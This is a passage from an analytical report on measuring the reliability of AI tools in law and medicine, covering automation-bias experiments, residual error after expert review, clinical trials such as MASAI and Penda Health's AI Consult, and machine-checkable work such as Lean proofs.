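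Williams also thinks that current guidance makes the wrong people responsible for measurement. It tells legal aid groups to establish their own error rates, and one New York judge resorted to improvised experiments while deciding a case. Williams would prefer shared tests for each legal task, kept up to date, and software that lets firms test tools on their own confidential documents. Each result would state the tool's version, the task, the jurisdiction and the kind of documents. Users would set their own limits, since an invented citation does less harm in an exploratory memo than in a court filing. Such evidence already exists for software that finds relevant documents for litigation, which courts have accepted for more than a decade.

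Williams argues that measuring generative AI is harder because every document it writes is unique, so ordinary statistical methods don't apply. This seems too strong, because experts could grade 500 tenancy agreements drafted by one tool, all different, and estimate how often its drafts contain a serious error. Williams wants failure rates for each task, which would require grading of this kind. He is right that it is expensive and that the results apply only to similar work.

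### How to read a validation study

A reader who wants to use a test result to decide whether to skip expert review can ask the following questions:

- Are the tasks like the intended work? They should come from the same jurisdiction or specialty, and from the same kind of user, including one who leaves out important facts.
- Could the vendor or the model have seen the tasks or their answers beforehand?
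- Which products are missing, and could vendors withdraw after seeing their results?
- Who graded the work, and did they know which answers came from the AI? If a model graded it, how closely did its verdicts match those of experts on the newest systems?
- Would the graders have noticed an error that nobody expected? The best evidence is a trial in which testers planted known errors and counted how many the graders found.
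- Who were the human experts, and did they have the time and tools they would normally use?
- Does the study count serious errors separately, or does it give only an average score?
- How many tasks did it include? A tool that makes a serious error in 1% of its answers has a 13% chance of getting through 200 questions without one.
- Which version of the product did the testers use, and has the product or the law changed since?
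- Who paid for the study, and can outsiders examine the tasks and the grading?
- Did anyone compare the AI's work with and without expert review? If not, the study can't show that review is unnecessary, however well the AI scored.

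## How well expert reviewers catch the machine's errors

A client who skips expert review loses protection only from the errors an expert would have caught. With an AI-drafted contract, she loses a lot if lawyers find nine in ten of the mistakes, but little beyond the lawyer's signature if they find one in ten.

Ordinary reviews don't reveal this detection rate, so researchers use questions with known answers or plant errors themselves.

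### Measuring automation bias

People show automation bias when they accept a machine's output despite having evidence that should have led them to reject it. Researchers measure it by giving some experts AI advice with planted errors and others correct advice or none, then comparing how well they do. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a professional follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which she fails to act because the machine didn't prompt her. Most experiments use planted wrong advice, so they mainly measure errors of commission.

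*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results of a trial with doctors in Pakistan, which Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) had planned in *Trust or Verify?*. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included evaluating its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual sources. The researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases for a randomly chosen half of the doctors.

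Doctors offered sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors offered flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% of cases with flawed ones. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

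These averages seem to include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap between them averaged about 28 points on the cases with planted errors. The trial had no group working without AI, so some of that gap may reflect the doctors missing out on good advice rather than being harmed by bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the level measured without AI.

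Dratsch and colleagues found much larger effects in mammography. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 45% among very experienced ones.

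Experts may defer to people much as they defer to AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which humans wrote all the advice but the researchers attributed some of it to an AI. Inaccurate advice made readers less accurate under either label. A partner reading a junior's draft might therefore also trust it too much.

### What 46 physicians did with an AI's answers

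In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied errors a system had made itself instead of planted ones. Their system, CORA, searches medical texts and answers questions with citations to the passages it used. In the experiment, it searched dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and the language model Llama-4 Scout wrote the answers.

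The 46 participants were physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer. The invitations did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The published counts are detailed enough to reconstruct what happened in all 736 decisions:

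| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). The physicians therefore did better with CORA than alone, but not as well as CORA by itself. They stopped 31 of its 92 wrong answers (34%). They also ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right, mostly because they stuck to their own mistake.

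The Vals AI test of legal research could not show whether an expert who sees two conflicting answers can tell which is right. These physicians were only moderately good at telling. They adopted CORA's answer in 64% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own in 65% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. An older trial, *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning*, had a similar result. Doctors scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

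CORA's citations both helped and misled physicians. When CORA was right and the physician was wrong, she switched to its answer 77% of the time if she thought at least one citation supported it, and 34% of the time if she didn't. When CORA was wrong and the physician was right, she kept her own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if she thought a citation supported CORA's, and in 23 of 25 if she didn't.

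The raters had good reason to take the citations seriously. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw support for its answer, and on 66% of the others. But a reviewer who relies on apparent support will miss the errors that look well supported. A passage may discuss the right disease and drug without containing the fact that settles the question.

The counts of 23 and 25 cases are small, and the researchers did not vary citation quality at random. Harder questions may have made wrong citations look convincing and also made physicians less sure of themselves. Some of the overall improvement may have come from physicians reconsidering their answers, since no group did so without CORA.

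The comparison with CORA alone probably makes the machine look better than it is. The questions came from the 45% of a larger set for which the system rated the evidence it found as sufficient. Physicians had less than two minutes per question on average, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. They also could not examine the patient, as they could in a clinic.

### Reviewers in other settings

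Automation bias may be weaker when experts do their normal work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence or none. The survey predates the results from Pakistan, where doctors diagnosed patients from written cases.

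Low rates of automation bias can also be misleading. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, and then saw an AI's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments. The paper reports this as a rate of about 7%, but the 560 include all the assessments in which the AI was right. The same calculation would give Chanda and colleagues' study a rate of 2% (17 in 736), even though physicians gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA wrongly contradicted it. Correct advice fixed only 29 mistakes in the tumour study, so when the experts changed their judgement to follow the AI, they were more often wrong than right.

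Reviewers do quite well in some settings. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists supervising AMIE, a medical language model, identified most of its hallucinations, and that the combination led to fewer errors overall. General cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, although that figure can't include any they missed. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor checking a note she dictated knows what it should contain, unlike a lawyer checking a research memo on an unfamiliar point.

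Experts find it harder to check somebody else's judgement. In *EduPanel* (2026), they reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had altered. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, spotting 55% of the ratings that were off by four points and 29% of those off by two.

Professionals can also trust a machine too little. In the trial *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a language model warned clinicians about possible mistakes in their work. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of its most serious alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%.

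Comparable experiments on practising lawyers and accountants are hard to find, and so are surveys of how often they check AI output. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed 380 law students in India, about 71% of whom had no formal training in the ethical use of AI. Students who had repeatedly come across invented citations rated how often they checked citations at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. John and colleagues suggest that people start checking after a bad experience, but it may be that students who check more find more fabrications. The ratings are also self-reported, and people tend to exaggerate their diligence.

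John and colleagues also gave three AI products 60 contract-law problems and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. ChatGPT gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or more on 4 problems, Perplexity did so on 9, and Meta AI on 19. A lawyer who checked only answers with low confidence ratings would have missed all of these errors.

### How many errors remain after review

Suppose the error rate is p, the detection rate is d, and reviewers correct the errors they find but change nothing else. Then a share p × (1 − d) of items will still have errors after review. With an error rate of 5% and a detection rate of 60%, this is 5% × 40% = 2%.

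But reviewers sometimes spoil good work, as Chanda and colleagues' physicians did. If f is the share of sound items that reviewers make wrong, the formula becomes

p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × f

If reviewers introduce errors into 1% of the sound contracts, the share that goes out wrong rises from 2% to about 3%. Above about 3.2%, review adds more errors than it removes. In the physicians' case, CORA got 12.5% of the answers wrong. The physicians corrected 34% of those errors but changed 10.4% of CORA's right answers to wrong ones. After their review, 17.4% of all answers were wrong, made up of 8.3% that they had failed to correct and 9.1% that CORA had originally got right.

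The harm reviewers do by spoiling sound contracts matters more as the AI improves. If the error rate falls to 0.5% and reviewers still find 60% of the errors, they do more harm than good once they spoil more than 0.3% of the sound contracts. A lawyer who reviews the work of a very reliable system should therefore check a source before she changes the substance of a clause.

### Rare errors and lost practice

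The detection rate will probably fall as the AI improves. A lawyer who finds a serious error in one contract out of ten has good reason to read the next one carefully. If she has found nothing in 300, she will start to skim, especially if she has other work to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's early experience of a system strongly shapes how they use it later, and the radiologists in Dratsch's study had seen ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one.

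Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that the same thing can happen within a single document. In their mathematical model of a language model, a legal brief begins with several correct passages and then cites an invented case. A lawyer who checked the opening paragraphs would become more confident just before reaching the error. They did not test this on lawyers, and their model is far simpler than any real system.

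If reviewers become less attentive as an AI improves, they can miss enough additional errors to cancel out the improvement. Suppose the AI makes errors in 5% of contracts and reviewers catch 60% of them, so 2% of contracts go out wrong. If the error rate falls to 3% but reviewers catch only 30% of errors, the share that go out wrong rises to 2.1%. If the error rate falls to 1%, however, clients are better off than they were at the start even if reviewers catch nothing. The danger is greatest when reviewers have relaxed because the AI has improved, but it still makes too many errors to go without review.

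Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. Lawyers learn what a good will contains largely by drafting wills, and a lawyer who only approves a machine's drafts gets less practice. A junior who starts out this way may never acquire the skill. Expertise seems to protect against bad advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, a higher level of training reduced the odds of automation bias by about 90%, though with so few participants the true effect could be much smaller.

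The best-known direct evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload between the two periods may explain some of the decline. It also measured how well doctors worked without AI rather than how well they would notice its mistakes. Still, a fall of a fifth within months is a good reason for firms to test their reviewers regularly.

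### Dropping review or redesigning it

Some people conclude from such results that expert review is hardly worth keeping. Chanda and colleagues' figures partly support this view, since patients would have received more correct answers from CORA alone. A client shouldn't pay for expert review if it adds errors.

But the only reason we know CORA did better alone is that the questions had an answer key, which a firm that stops reviewing its wills doesn't have. In the example where 5% of wills contain errors and review catches 60% of those, dropping review would raise the share that go out wrong from 2% to 5%. However, weak review lowers the standard that an unreviewed system has to meet. A system with an error rate of 2% would match the lawyers' reviewed work in this example, provided its errors were no more serious.

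The other conclusion is that firms should change how experts review. One proposal is for experts to form their own judgement before they see the machine's. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this, and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. A hospital could instead compare the doctor's first judgement with the AI's and send every disagreement to a second doctor who doesn't know which answer came from the AI. The second doctor would then review all 48 of those decisions, but the hospital would need second opinions on at least 219 of the 736 decisions, or 30%.

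Forming an independent judgement of a long document would mean drafting it again. A lawyer reviewing a client's will could instead list what it has to cover before she opens the draft. This is quicker and might help her catch omissions, which reviewers find especially difficult. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions.

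Links to sources save time, but it is less clear that they make review more accurate. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that breaks the transcript of a witness's testimony into separate facts, each linked to its source lines. The prototype shows which facts a summary has left out and which statements its citations don't fully support. In one example, a summary mentions a $10 million life insurance policy, but the cited lines confirm the amount and not that it was life insurance. The prototype addresses the weakness that misled CORA's users, but the paper reports no trial with lawyers. It cites a study in which highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust and reduced their editing time. Without a count of the errors that remained, those results could reflect either better or more careless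 review.

A firm can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in their ordinary work. If they find 30 of 50, their detection rate is probably between 46% and 74%, which is imprecise but much better than a guess. Planted errors can also improve review, because reviewers who know that a test may come have a reason to keep reading carefully. The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones, and the firm must remove them before the documents go out.

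Reviewers need time as well. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts under time pressure did not follow wrong advice more often, but when they did follow it, their estimates were further from the truth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations and were less likely to correct a wrong one if doing so took extra effort. A reviewer who has to fill in a form to reject a draft but can approve it with one click will probably approve too many.

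The 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is the best evidence so far that redesign can work. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, as well as a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average assessment by three models from different families. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

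The trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure or the traffic light made the difference. Such warnings may also shift errors from one kind to another. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) found that when the AI withheld its advice on uncertain cases, clinicians made fewer errors caused by bad advice but missed more conditions. If all three models behind a traffic light make the same mistake, the doctor will see a green light on a wrong answer, which may mislead her as CORA's apparently supportive citations did.

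## Trials and field studies that measure outcomes

Trials and field studies can measure whether AI-produced work achieves its purpose, such as whether a will holds up or a demand letter gets a creditor paid. They count these outcomes over all cases and compare them with outcomes under an alternative, such as the usual service. Unlike test scores, these outcomes also depend on what happens before and after the AI answers, including whether people asked the right question, understood the answer and acted on it.

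*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports an Oxford-led trial in which Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine that they had one of ten medical problems, such as a sudden, severe headache. Participants named the conditions they suspected and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned most of them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and told the rest to use whatever they would normally use at home.

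When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and people without a model had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as people without a model.

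On its own, GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time. In conversation with participants, it did so only 65.7% of the time, often because participants left out symptoms. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information. The rate fell by at least another 31 percentage points because participants left the relevant condition out of their final answers. This is understandable, since the models suggested about two conditions per conversation and only a third of the suggestions were right. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

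Tests without real users did not predict these problems. The models' scores on exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models, and simulated patients, played by a language model, did better than real people. According to mivision, senior author Adam Mahdi argues that AI systems need testing with real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials.

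The models in the trial are now old, and newer ones may be better at getting users to mention symptoms they left out. The participants weren't ill, so the trial could measure only what they said they would do, not what happened to their health. Someone with a real headache might also read the answers more carefully.

### Final outcomes and stand-ins

A final outcome is the result the client wants from the work, such as recovering from an illness or getting her money back. A stand-in is something easier to measure that people hope will rise and fall with it. Common stand-ins are speed, volume of work and agreement with experts, which Utah's prescribing pilots report. Researchers have good reasons to use stand-ins, because final outcomes may be rare, take years to appear and depend on many things besides the AI. But a stand-in is informative only if somebody has checked that improving it also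 improves the final outcome.

In software, AI tools have increased coding activity much more than the release or use of new software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, comparing those who took up AI tools with similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits (saved changes to code) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But according to MIT Sloan, developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total usage.

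They explain this by bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and release it, and faster coding doesn't speed up those steps. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. The standard formula for two inputs with this elasticity shows what follows. If A is AI effort, H is human effort and both matter equally, output is

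(½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A and H both start at 1 and A rises to 2.8 (a 180% increase) while H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but the result is close to the 30% increase in releases.

A manager who counted commits would think that AI had nearly tripled her team's output. The study was not randomised, so developers who adopted the tools may have differed from the rest in other ways. It also doesn't show that the new apps are bad, since people have limited time for apps. But it shows why a firm shouldn't judge the effect of dropping expert review by how much more work it completes. Review is one of the human steps that slow a project down, so dropping it will probably increase the number of releases even if they get worse.

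### Breast screening with one radiologist instead of two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden tested what happens when AI takes over part of an expert review. The AI was a neural network that rates X-rays for signs of cancer, not a language model.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to mammography screening with AI or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software rated each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans rated 1 to 9 and two read those rated 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

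Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the numbers of cancers found and reports that the AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
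| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The researchers decided in advance to accept AI screening if its rate of interval cancers was at most 20% higher than the rate with standard screening. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI screening therefore met this criterion, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. AusDoc nevertheless credited AI in its headline with cutting them by 12%, and ecancer made a similar claim. The difference was about 11 women out of some 53,000 in each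 group.

A firm that wants to drop a reviewer should likewise ask whether the results get worse by more than it can accept. Someone has to choose that limit. In MASAI, a 20% increase in interval cancers would have meant roughly one more for every 2,800 women, and people would disagree about whether to accept that in return for nearly halving the workload.

AI screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Because the groups were random, they should have started with about the same number of cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have come to light after the two years, or never. Finding a cancer earlier may save a life, but finding one that would never have come to light leads to needless treatment. According to the position paper, the additional detection is more likely to be a benefit, because most of the additional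 cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Counting deaths would settle the question, but that takes much longer, and the number of interval cancers is partly a substitute for it.

The MASAI trial reduced expert review but did not remove it, since at least one radiologist read every scan. It is good evidence on whether a law firm that has two lawyers read every contract could, in principle, reduce its review in a similar way. It provides little evidence on whether a firm could go from one lawyer per contract to none.

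### A second pair of eyes in Nairobi

Of the language models described here, the one with the most thorough outcome studies checks experts' work, rather than the reverse. It is used at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical education and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background while the clinical officer types notes. It shows a green light if it finds no problem, a yellow light if it has optional advice, and a red light if it finds a serious problem, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

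The first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared clinicians with and without the tool over nearly 40,000 visits. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. But when Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

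The errors and the patients' answers seem to measure very different things. The study's figures imply that doctors judged more than half of visits without AI to have a treatment error, yet fewer than one patient in twenty was still unwell a week later. Most people with a cough or a fever get better whatever the clinic does. Patients can also be pleased with bad care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), possibly because they had wanted the medicines.

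The doctors' ratings have weaknesses too. Two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. The doctors also saw only the notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the doctors' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may be because a language model was grading notes that another language model had helped to shape.

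The comparison of patients' health is also weak evidence, because about 60% of patients did not respond. The 2026 trial *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* followed fewer patients but reached nearly all of them, and an independent panel of doctors judged the results. The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,347 of their patients for 14 days. They counted a treatment as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

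Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial randomised clinicians, not patients, and some clinics supplied far more patients to one group than to the other, which probably explains why the adjustment reversed the direction of the result. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the control group. If patients at clinics like this one were more likely to need further care, the raw figures would make AI look worse than it was. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures and adds that it was not statistically significant. Without that qualification, the figure makes the evidence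 seem much stronger than it is.

The proxy measures improved again, with an expert panel considerably more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had AI Consult. But there was no measurable improvement in the correct use of antibiotics or in the treatment of high blood pressure or child malnutrition.

### Why rare failures need large trials

The trial could have detected a halving of treatment failures from 2% to 1%, but not a modest improvement. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people that each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

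n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average failure rate of the two groups and d is the difference between them. A trial needs about 2,400 people per group to distinguish a 2% failure rate from a 1% rate. (The Kenyan trial needed more, partly because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.) To distinguish 2% from 1.8%, a trial needs about 75,000 per group. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the Kenyan trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

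AI Consult may therefore help patients slightly, or it may improve notes and plans without affecting how patients feel two weeks later. The researchers estimate that it leads to between 13 fewer and one more treatment failure per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit or a large increase in failures is unlikely. There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions in the AI group and 17 in the control group, which is far too few to compare the groups on rare harms.

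More trial results may come soon. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls the Kenyan trial one of the first to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes, and the trial's paper cites two other randomised trials of medical chatbots from 2026. But even if larger trials find a clear benefit, the Kenyan results can't justify unreviewed AI prescriptions, because a clinician made every decision.

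### What a legal trial would count

None of the legal evidence described so far measures outcomes in this way. Vals AI had lawyers grade answers, Charlotin's database lists failures, and Garfield's figure of half a million pounds "recovered or resolved" has no comparison group.

Debt collection would be a good place to start because the outcome is money, which usually arrives within months. A firm could let its AI system draft every claim and have a lawyer review a random half before they are sent. A year later, it would count how much each creditor had received after costs, including creditors who gave up. Suppose 60% of creditors recover their money with lawyer review, and the firm wants to know whether that falls to 55% without it. By the same rule of thumb, it would need about 1,560 claims in each group. Garfield's users started some 600 claims in a little over a year, so a firm of that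 size would need more than five years to start that many. Several firms could pool their cases if their systems and clients were similar.

A trial that measures outcomes is not practical for wills, because the outcome may be decades away. Researchers would have to use a substitute measure, such as the number of serious defects lawyers find in a random sample when they aren't told how each will was made. That would be much better than counting completed wills or satisfied customers, but the lawyers would miss some defects that matter in court.

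### Are trials too slow?

AI companies release new models faster than researchers can finish trials. MASAI enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) notes that MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of the software. The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o, and its paper calls the results a "temporal benchmark" because newer models will probably do better. On this view, clients can learn from trials only about products that should no longer be in use.

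How serious the delay is depends on how long the outcome takes to appear. Interval cancers take two years to count, so MASAI could not have been quick. In Kenya, the researchers enrolled all their patients in less than three months and followed each for two weeks, then submitted the paper five months later. The journal took almost another six months to accept it. Most of the delay came after follow-up ended, and publishing the results earlier would have avoided much of it. Researchers can also publish safety results from long trials before they end. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) analysed MASAI's first 80,000 or so participants more than two years before the main result. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the analysis showed no decline in the number of cancers found.

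Researchers can also test a procedure instead of a particular model version. AI Consult consists of instructions, rules about when to check the notes and a set of coloured lights, and Penda designed it so that any suitable model could do the checking. Much of what Penda learned had little to do with GPT-4o. In early tests, for example, the tool checked the notes only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change, a problem that a better model would not have solved.

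A model's error rate does not carry over to a new version so easily. MASAI's procedure sends scans with a rating of 10 to two radiologists, so if a new version of the software gives fewer tens, fewer women get a second reading. A tested procedure should therefore include a test for each new version, such as running it on old scans with known outcomes. The case for relying on a trial of an earlier version is also weaker when no expert reviews the work. If an update makes AI Consult worse, a clinician may notice the strange advice and ignore it, but a decline in an unreviewed will-drafting service might go unnoticed for years.

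Clinics can also keep measuring after the trial. Penda can run AI Consult in what it calls shadow mode, where the tool checks the notes but the clinician doesn't see its output. A clinic could use this to try a new model on current patients before anyone acts on its advice. Shadow mode can also reveal cases where not using a tool may have harmed a patient. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who had no access to AI Consult, which had raised several red alerts about the case. This is only one case, and nobody can know whether the alerts would have saved the patient.

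Penda also tracks how many visits end with a red light still showing. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups. After Penda made the tool more reliable and coached clinicians to act on its alerts, the rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the rest. A clinic can follow this rate every day, but it is a proxy that the AI itself calculates. The independent doctors found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the treatment light stayed red and in 34% of those where it was green. For diagnostic tests, the colour had no clear relation to errors. A falling rate is encouraging, but someone still has to check what happens to patients.

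Continuous measurement could make very large trials affordable. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so if it could follow up every one, it would take a little over four months to reach the 139,000 people Mateen mentions. Its telephone calls reach fewer than 40% of patients, so at that rate reaching that number would take about eleven months. This is still quick enough to be useful if Penda randomly assigns clinicians and does not change the tool too much in the meantime.

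However, a comparison group may become difficult to keep. METR (2026) found that its latest experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers gave unreliable results, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The developers who depend most on AI are probably the most likely to stay away, so METR thinks the experiment underestimates the benefit. A trial of expert review can avoid this problem by letting both groups use AI and varying only whether an expert reads the work before the client relies on it.

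## Work that can be checked by machine

Trials are slow because researchers have to wait for the outcome, but with some kinds of work, anyone can check the finished product at once. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. If she tries the prime numbers in order, she needs 23 divisions to find 83 × 97, but only one multiplication to check it. That multiplication would expose a wrong answer whether it came from a mathematician, a language model or a guess.

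With a check like this, she doesn't have to trust the producer, only the check. How much she gains depends on how often the check passes bad work. Let q be the share of the producer's work that is right, and s the share of wrong work that the check passes. If the check passes everything that is right, the share of accepted work that is right is

q / (q + (1 − q) × s)

| Wrong work that the check passes | Accepted work that is right, if the producer is right 10% of the time | The same, if the producer is right 50% of the time |
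|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 20 | 69% | 95% |
| 1 in 5 | 36% | 83% |

A nearly perfect check makes even a producer who is usually wrong safe to use if, as the table assumes, the producer gets only one attempt. An AI agent can keep revising its work until it passes, so the check has to be stricter when the agent can make more attempts. If the agent can't do a task and the check passes one bad attempt in 20 at random, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will pass.

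### What Lean checks

Mathematicians have the strictest check, which works on proofs written in Lean, a programming language in which a person or an AI can write out both a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems, and it rejects the proof if, for example, a wrong sign breaks the argument. The kernel can't check proofs in ordinary prose, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

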